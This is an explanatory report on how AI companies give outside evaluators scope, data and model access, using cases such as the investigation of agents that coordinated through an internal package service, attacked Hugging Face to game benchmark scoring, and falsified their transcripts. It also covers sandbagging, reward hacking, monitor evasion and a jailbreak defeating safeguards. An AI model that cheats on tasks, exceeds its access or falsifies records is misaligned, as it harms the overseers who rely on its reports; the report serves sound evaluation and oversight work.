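# Bringing outside evaluators into an AI company: scope, communication, confidentiality and secure access

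## What outside evaluators do and what they need from a developer

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its evidence that they are safe. The company, usually called the developer, also runs its own tests. For the most capable models, both kinds of testing concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developer's control. Outsiders can catch mistakes that the developer's staff no longer notice, and some know things about viruses or hacking that the staff don't. But they can do little of this without understanding the system, and developers keep much of that knowledge secret, either because it is dangerous or because competitors would want it.

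In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and the non-profit SecureBio tests what models know about biology. Commercial testers include Irregular, a security company, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Governments also have their own institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

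### The parts of a test

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, and a later checkpoint may behave differently. The checkpoint runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits how long it may work. A capable model can score badly in a poor harness. Each run produces a transcript, a full record of the model's actions. If the developer shares the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, the transcript includes that too.

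Most released models refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder for evaluators to find out what the models could do without those refusals. Developers can give evaluators a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, including harmful ones.

Evaluators classify their access by how much of the model they can examine. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the model's internal activity as it runs. These terms describe only access to the model. An evaluator with black-box access may still read the developer's internal documents and question staff, which for some assessments matters more than having access to the weights.

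An evaluation result describes a specific checkpoint, tested with a specific harness and safeguards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Evaluators need to know those settings to say what their result describes.

### Three functions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, divides outside evaluators' work into three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. It mainly describes what member companies do or have considered doing, so it gives the developers' view. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a fairly clear example of each function, although OpenAI uses different names for its categories.

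Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Evaluators may rerun the developer's tests, review the design of those tests, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. OpenAI asked for a design review when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and train further. To estimate how dangerous a malicious actor could make the models, OpenAI itself trained them towards harmful abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared records of test runs and details of its training method with outside assessors over several weeks. The assessors sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

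A review of this kind cannot catch errors in the code or in how a test was run, but replication can. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication often reveals bugs in the original testing or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. It is also more demanding, since the evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.

Evaluators test the robustness of a developer's conclusion by checking whether it holds under their own methods. Before GPT-5's release, METR estimated the model's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. OpenAI also used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints and some of its internal results. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model both with and without its safety measures.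 Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. Agreement between independent methods is better evidence than the same method run twice, provided the outside method is sound, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators' methods vary in quality.

In supplementation, outside evaluators provide expertise the developer lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to work through scenarios they had designed, from start to finish, with a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its decision to release both systems. The exercise also tested OpenAI's existing claims about how much the model could help a novice,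 so it was not purely supplementation.

### What evaluators need, and why developers hesitate

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside experts can supplement a developer's internal teams well when they fit smoothly into those teams. The Forum says this requires clear communication channels, well-defined scopes of work, and ways for the experts to understand the system's context while confidentiality and security controls stay in place. A scope of work is the written agreement on which questions, models, dates, data and methods an evaluation covers.

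The Forum attaches these conditions only to supplementation, but the other functions seem to need them too. An evaluator cannot confirm a claim without knowing exactly what the claim is and which checkpoint it concerns. Independent testers need less contact with staff, and probably should have less, but they still need to know which safeguards were switched on.

An evaluator who doesn't know which safeguards are active can underestimate what a model is able to do. Suppose a biologist has one week of black-box access to a new model. It gives thin answers to her questions about handling viruses, so she reports that it would be of little help to an attacker. Nobody told her that a separate filter was removing the detailed answers before they reached her. Her finding applies only to the model with the filter in place, and an attacker who gets around the filter will find the model far more capable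 than she reported.

Now suppose the developer gives her the helpful-only model, a description of what triggers the filter, and the list of prompts that have defeated it so far. Her conclusion can now be right, but her laptop holds a guide to breaking the safeguards of a public product. A theft or a carelessly edited appendix could give that guide to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

Commercial secrets produce the same difficulty. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who described this as a key sticking point. Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, the person said, and the two sides end up disputing redactions, the passages a developer removes from a report before publication. Anthropic's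 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing resources and training methods as examples of what the company will not publish. Both are plausibly relevant to risk. How a developer trained a model affects what the model learned to do, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the training has to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Developers have described two different policies for dealing with this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they have shown that they can handle it safely. Anthropic writes that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Minimum disclosure is the standard rule in security because nobody can leak what they never had. Its weakness is that deciding what is necessary takes both the developer's knowledge of what information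 exists and the evaluator's knowledge of what the question requires. The biologist in the example could not have asked about a filter she had never heard of. Minimum disclosure therefore protects the quality of the evaluation only if the two sides talk enough for the evaluator to discover what she is missing.

### From short tests to embedded evaluators

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. Early in 2024 Google gave outside groups some weeks of black-box access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters. In this early work, evaluators examined a single, nearly finished model, mostly from the outside. By the time of GPT-5 in August 2025, as described above, some evaluators could read the chain of thought and test versions with fewer safeguards. METR later reviewed several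 of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which argue that the risks from the company's models are acceptable, so outside evaluators were examining the developer's reasoning as well as the model.

The larger change came in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems did things their developers had not expected. In the best-known incident, in July, many AI agents accessed the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for a period with access to internal systems and staff. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations called on every frontier company to do the same. Anthropic announced a first arrangement with Accenture in September and a second with METR on 15 October. Reuters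 reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators in November (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Some outside evaluators still get little time to test a model before release. In 2026, SecureBio agreed on five business days to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations follow, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before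 release, and that he expects this to get worse.

### Pledges, the White House accord and state law

Most outside assessment still rests on promises. The broadest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a single page that executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

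- internal controls that track a model's behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that verifies that the monitoring works and fixes what does not
- third-party auditors who assess the controls independently
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

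Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York have similar AI safety laws but don't require audits.

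The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires that the auditor have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

There is some doubt about who could do this work. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Latham & Watkins cautions that traditional auditors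 may lack expertise in AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the independence the Act requires.

Both the accord and the Illinois law mainly create demand for auditors to check whether the developer's controls work or whether it has complied with the statute. Illinois does not include an independent test of the model in the required contents of the audit report. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice under the AI Act also covers external evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, wants laws that mandate third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, he told NPR, the companies "have all the bargaining power", and an evaluator's main protection is choosing which terms to accept.

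## Writing the scope of work

An evaluator who has to decide which terms to accept needs them in writing, and most of them belong in the scope of work. Before testing starts, the two sides should agree on:

- the claim or question under test, worded so that both sides would recognise an answer
- the exact model versions, and which safeguards are on
- the period that the evidence must cover
- the data the evaluator will get, how the developer will select it, and which staff will answer questions
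- the number of people and working days, the computing budget, and any cap on queries
- the subjects they are leaving out
- who may change the scope, and on what grounds
- what the evaluator may say publicly about the limits of the work

Each of these affects what the evaluator can conclude. Dates matter, for example, because developers keep changing their systems. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents (an agent is a model that acts on its own through software tools). They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI went on expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The cut-off gave them a stable target, but the system had changed by the time they finished. OpenAI told them it had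 since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A scope can set aside a day or two for retesting, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's word that the fixes work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that every finding come with its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and that it expire when a key assumption stops being true. They think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

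The right to describe limits matters because evaluators can do very different amounts of work and still call it a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated at the top that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later, and for this one Anthropic had also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews come from METR and concern the same Risk Report, so without the statements about access a reader would probably give them equal weight.

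### Specific claims or an open search

The wording of the question determines whether the evaluator checks a list of specific claims or searches a defined area for anything worrying. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 include one of each, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success). It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run.

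With specific claims, the evaluator knows what evidence to ask for, and readers can see afterwards which claims held up. Apollo may also list the questions it couldn't assess. But a developer that chooses its own claims will tend to pick ones it expects to pass, and a danger that no claim covers may get no attention. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, and to compare a company's practices with regulations, industry best practice and the company's stated policies, as well as check its claims.

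Claims that something never happened are especially hard to confirm. One clear counterexample would refute the claim about internal use, but to confirm it, Apollo would need nearly complete records and a reliable way to recognise subversion in them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises the more basic objection that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore confirm a reported score and learn little about the danger. This objection seems right for loss of control, but it has less force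 for narrower claims, such as that a filter blocks a given set of prompts.

An open search lets the evaluator follow up on surprises, but the results are harder to interpret. If METR's report on the training run doesn't mention a particular kind of sabotage, readers can't tell whether METR looked for it and found nothing or spent its time elsewhere. METR could partly fix this by listing the searches it ran and how much data each one covered. Two evaluators with the same freedom may also look at different things, which makes it hard to compare developers. An open search is still limited by the material it covers. METR's first assessment covers one run, so it could miss a behaviour that models picked up in other training.

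If the budget allows, I expect the best scope to combine the two by naming a few claims on which the evaluator must reach a verdict and reserving some time for whatever else turns up.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used a fixed list of questions, and its published timetable shows how each term of the scope affected the evidence.

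In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the internal service they installed software from. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag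 obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It contained seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
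5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions from a longer list that METR had published the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes that proposal. METR also wanted investigators to establish whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour could be traced to particular parts of training. To answer these questions, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The agreement with OpenAI left out both questions, as well as whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could therefore describe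 in detail what the agents did, but had no mandate to find out why training had produced agents that would do it.

### Dates and exclusions

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could confirm the end date from the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, but checking the start date was out of scope.

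In practice the investigators studied about a week. They saw one transcript from before 7 July, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from the days between. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the scope to the single week of the attack. The written scope covered a longer period, but the newspaper's description fits the evidence the investigators had.

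Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were already leaving each other notes through Artifactory during training in May, and had used a flaw in it to reach the internet by the end of that month. The investigators had to leave this aside, along with the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, how well the company's safeguards worked, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

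Some exclusions are reasonable when three people have two days, but an excluded subject can still affect an answer inside the scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the agreed period ended. By 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought such editing was unlikely to have altered their copy much, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from that week. The end date therefore weakened their answer to the fifth question, about concealment. Another exclusion weakened their answer to the second question. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on the board, but investigating this was out of scope.

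When the two sides agree on an end date, they should probably ask whether a person or an agent could have changed the evidence between that date and the day the developer copies it. If so, the evaluator also needs the records for those days, even if the questions don't cover them.

### From two days to six

OpenAI planned one two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. Each time, it raised its limit on how fast they could run its models. The limit was set in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

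| Visit | Transcripts | Tokens per minute | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | 40 million | Too little for confident conclusions, since they didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | The main kinds of message, approximate times, and that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | The sequence of events, who directed whom, and that agents had falsified parts of the record |

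OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To estimate how much this search missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

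For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and provided every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that matched a search for the board's address. When the investigators repeated the test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set recorded a bit over 90% of it.

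The extra data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit, they learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also discovered that agents had learned to run one command while the transcript recorded another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained such falsified entries, though all the ones they found were small tests.

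The agreement, as far as Wijk and colleagues describe it, did not entitle the investigators to any of this. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for fuller data, but said they would go ahead without it if they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken substantially more time. In their second report, the investigators then stated that most of the attack might be missing, and OpenAI assembled the larger set. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, although it could redact other non-public information. The investigators' freedom to report gaps seems to have given OpenAI a reason to fill them.

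This worked because OpenAI was willing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and they note that developers currently have substantial influence over the scope and timing of assessments that use non-public information. A practical middle course is to write the completeness test into the scope. For instance, the two sides could agree that the evaluator will trace 100 random messages, and that if it matches fewer than 90, the developer will either supply more data or let the evaluator publish the figure.

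### Too much to read

Three investigators working for six days have 18 person-days. Reading 1,300 transcripts in that time means about 72 per person per day, or roughly eight minutes each in a ten-hour day. The load was heavier in practice because about 1,000 of the transcripts arrived only for the last visit, which left each person with around 170 new ones per day.

Nobody can read a transcript of this kind in eight minutes. Many were several million tokens long, and one million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at an ordinary speed.

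The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for particular behaviours, such as helping other agents or evading security checks, and picked out passages for humans to read. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free. METR accepts credits from developers for such assessments, but not payment.

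Money and computing power did not remove the bottleneck. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for several of the searches the investigators did not have time to read much of the output. The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and tended to accept the rogue agents' own view of what they were doing.

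GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not see it lie to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

The scope for this kind of work should specify which AI tools the evaluator may use for analysis. The model's cybersecurity filters hindered the analysis of transcripts full of hacking until OpenAI provided access without them. Using another company's model would reduce the risk that a model conceals misbehaviour by copies of itself, but would require the developer to let a competitor's system process confidential transcripts. An open-weight model (one anybody can download) running on the developer's own machines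 would avoid that problem, if it were capable enough.

The most important remaining gap was the lack of access to the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model with one condition changed, such as giving it only solvable tasks, to see whether it would behave differently. The answer to the seventh question, on whether the benchmark contributed, therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did during the incident. The agents often called their tasks impossible when justifying cheating, so the answer is plausible, but an experiment would have been much better evidence.

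### How many runs a conclusion needs

When an evaluator can run the model, the computing budget determines how rare a behaviour it can expect to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that a single run is harmless is 0.999, and the chance that *n* runs are all harmless is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the evaluator needs

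0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 runs are therefore needed to see the behaviour even once. Dividing 3 by the behaviour's rate gives the approximate number of runs needed. If the behaviour never appears in a test, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible after no sightings (95% confidence) |
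|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 10% | About 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 26% | About 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 95% | About 1 in 1,000 |

An evaluator who does 300 runs and never sees a behaviour can conclude that it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of runs under the test conditions. But a developer whose model performs a million tasks a day could still see thousands of cases daily. It makes sense to decide first what rate would be worrying, then work out how many runs are needed to detect it. If the developer offers only 300 runs, both sides then know in advance that the evaluator won't be able to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

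The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the evaluator's software misses half the cases, the number of runs has to double, to about 6,000. In the Hugging Face investigation, the first search for deception missed the falsified entries, and sample size doesn't fully explain why. On their first visit the investigators ran several searches on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, and finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is still consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. But if 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, as in the final set, a random 30 would include at least one about nine times out of ten. The search therefore probably failed to detect falsified entries that were in its sample.

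It also assumes the runs are independent. The 1,300 transcripts came from agents that were talking to each other, so in some respects they are closer to a single observation than to 1,300. They provide a good deal of evidence about what happened on that message board, but very little about how often OpenAI's agents would organise themselves this way if the company launched them again.

Evaluators are more likely to observe a behaviour if they search for conditions that make it more common, for example by giving the model impossible tasks. A few hundred runs might then be plenty to show that the behaviour exists, but they would not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The scope should therefore specify whether the developer wants to know if the behaviour exists or how often it happens in ordinary use.

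### How long evaluators have had

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers, covering models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4. For three of them, it gives the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release: two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind, and more than five at xAI. These figures come largely from the companies' own answers to a survey, and because they are maximums, the typical evaluator may well have had less. The Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI's maximum falls short of the AEF-1 standard's 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice lists time among the things that developers must provide.

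A cap on queries can restrict a test as much as a deadline can. Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers get, while the Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limit. If a cap allows 200 runs a day, the 3,000 runs in the example above would take 15 working days, which is all of a three-week engagement.

Broader assessments now get more time. METR lists one risk assessment that ran from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will have around 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Incident investigators will often have to finish sooner than broader assessments do, because OpenAI and others need to know quickly what went wrong.

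Evaluators also lose some of the agreed time if the data comes late. On their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators received the full copy of the message board late on the final day, with almost no time left to use it. A scope can guard against this by having the agreed days begin only once the evaluator has confirmed that the accounts work and the data has arrived.

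## Giving evaluators the information and model access they need

Besides access, evaluators need to know exactly which model they are testing. In November 2025 METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second would be the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its published results on runs from after the warning, although it sent OpenAI a first draft only two days after receiving it. Without the warning, METR could have mistaken the effects of a bug for limits of the model.

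A checkpoint can also differ from the released model because the developer keeps training it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release. An evaluator who isn't told about the changes will report on a version that is never released. Starting early gives evaluators more time but makes it more likely that the model will change after they test it. A reasonable compromise is to do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small part of it on the final one.

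### Harness, safeguards, reasoning and the developer's own results

The harness's token budget can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator who took the score at 10 million tokens as the model's limit would have badly underestimated it. Even the score at 100 million is only a lower bound, because performance was still rising at that budget.

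OpenAI now asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness. This is a sensible minimum, but the developer's harness isn't always the strongest. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under an hour in Codex, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own harness. METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both, but it expected them to be reasonably comparable.

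If evaluators don't know which safeguards are on, they can mistake a refusal for inability, as the biologist in the earlier example did, or present a helpful-only model's answers as what an ordinary customer would get. The results of safeguard tests also depend on how hard the evaluator attacks. The UK institute found a single attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Its testers used Codex to build a custom harness that applied the attack across whole conversations. If they had tried only simple prompts, they might have concluded that the safeguards held.

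Evaluators who read the chain of thought to look for sandbagging also need to know whether training affected what the model writes there. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model may have learned to leave it out, so its absence would be weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly (METR, 2026). METR was somewhat reassured by this. Because OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought and its monitoring had caught the incidents, METR reasoned that worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. On this reasoning, evaluators need information about the training and the developer's internal monitoring to distinguish a model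 that has improved from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't provide that information.

The developer's own results matter most when the evaluator's measurements fail. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours |
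| Discard the run | About 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Without those scores, an evaluator who picked one row of the table could have reported either a modest improvement or a very large one. METR's conclusion is probably right, but it depends partly on scores that METR did not produce.

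### What OpenAI wants reports to disclose

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports include the following for models that act as agents, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates the most a model can do, or tests safeguards
- the tasks, in enough detail to show which skills or failures they measure
- the system under test, with its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
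- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, and how confirmed problems changed the score

Evaluators should choose a harness based on the claim they want to make. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To find the most that one model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build, even if no other model has been tested that way.

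OpenAI names five things that can distort a score. A model may find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task (reward hacking), refuse, deliberately underperform, or have seen the answers in training. The task itself may also be broken, for instance because a necessary file is missing. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.4 initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and removing those cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

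OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. If one attempt at a cyberattack costs $50 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $50 / 0.05 = $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so reporting only the 5% success rate would be falsely reassuring.

The list is good, but it omits two facts that outsiders can't discover themselves: how training affected the chain of thought, and whether the developer has results that contradict the evaluator's. Both facts matter most when evaluating misalignment, and OpenAI says it isn't trying to settle how third parties should do that.

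### The assurances METR asked for

METR had already asked about these facts in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Lucas Sato of METR later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the published GPT-5 report left out the checklist's exact wording and some of its details.

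A fuller account appeared in November with the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which METR again relied on OpenAI's assertions about expected capabilities, training, methods of drawing out performance, and what the model could access. OpenAI's assurances were, in summary:

- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
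- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.
- It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

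Each assurance removes a way METR could have been wrong without knowing it. For example, if OpenAI had an internal tool that doubled the model's performance, METR could not have discovered this by testing the model in its own harness.

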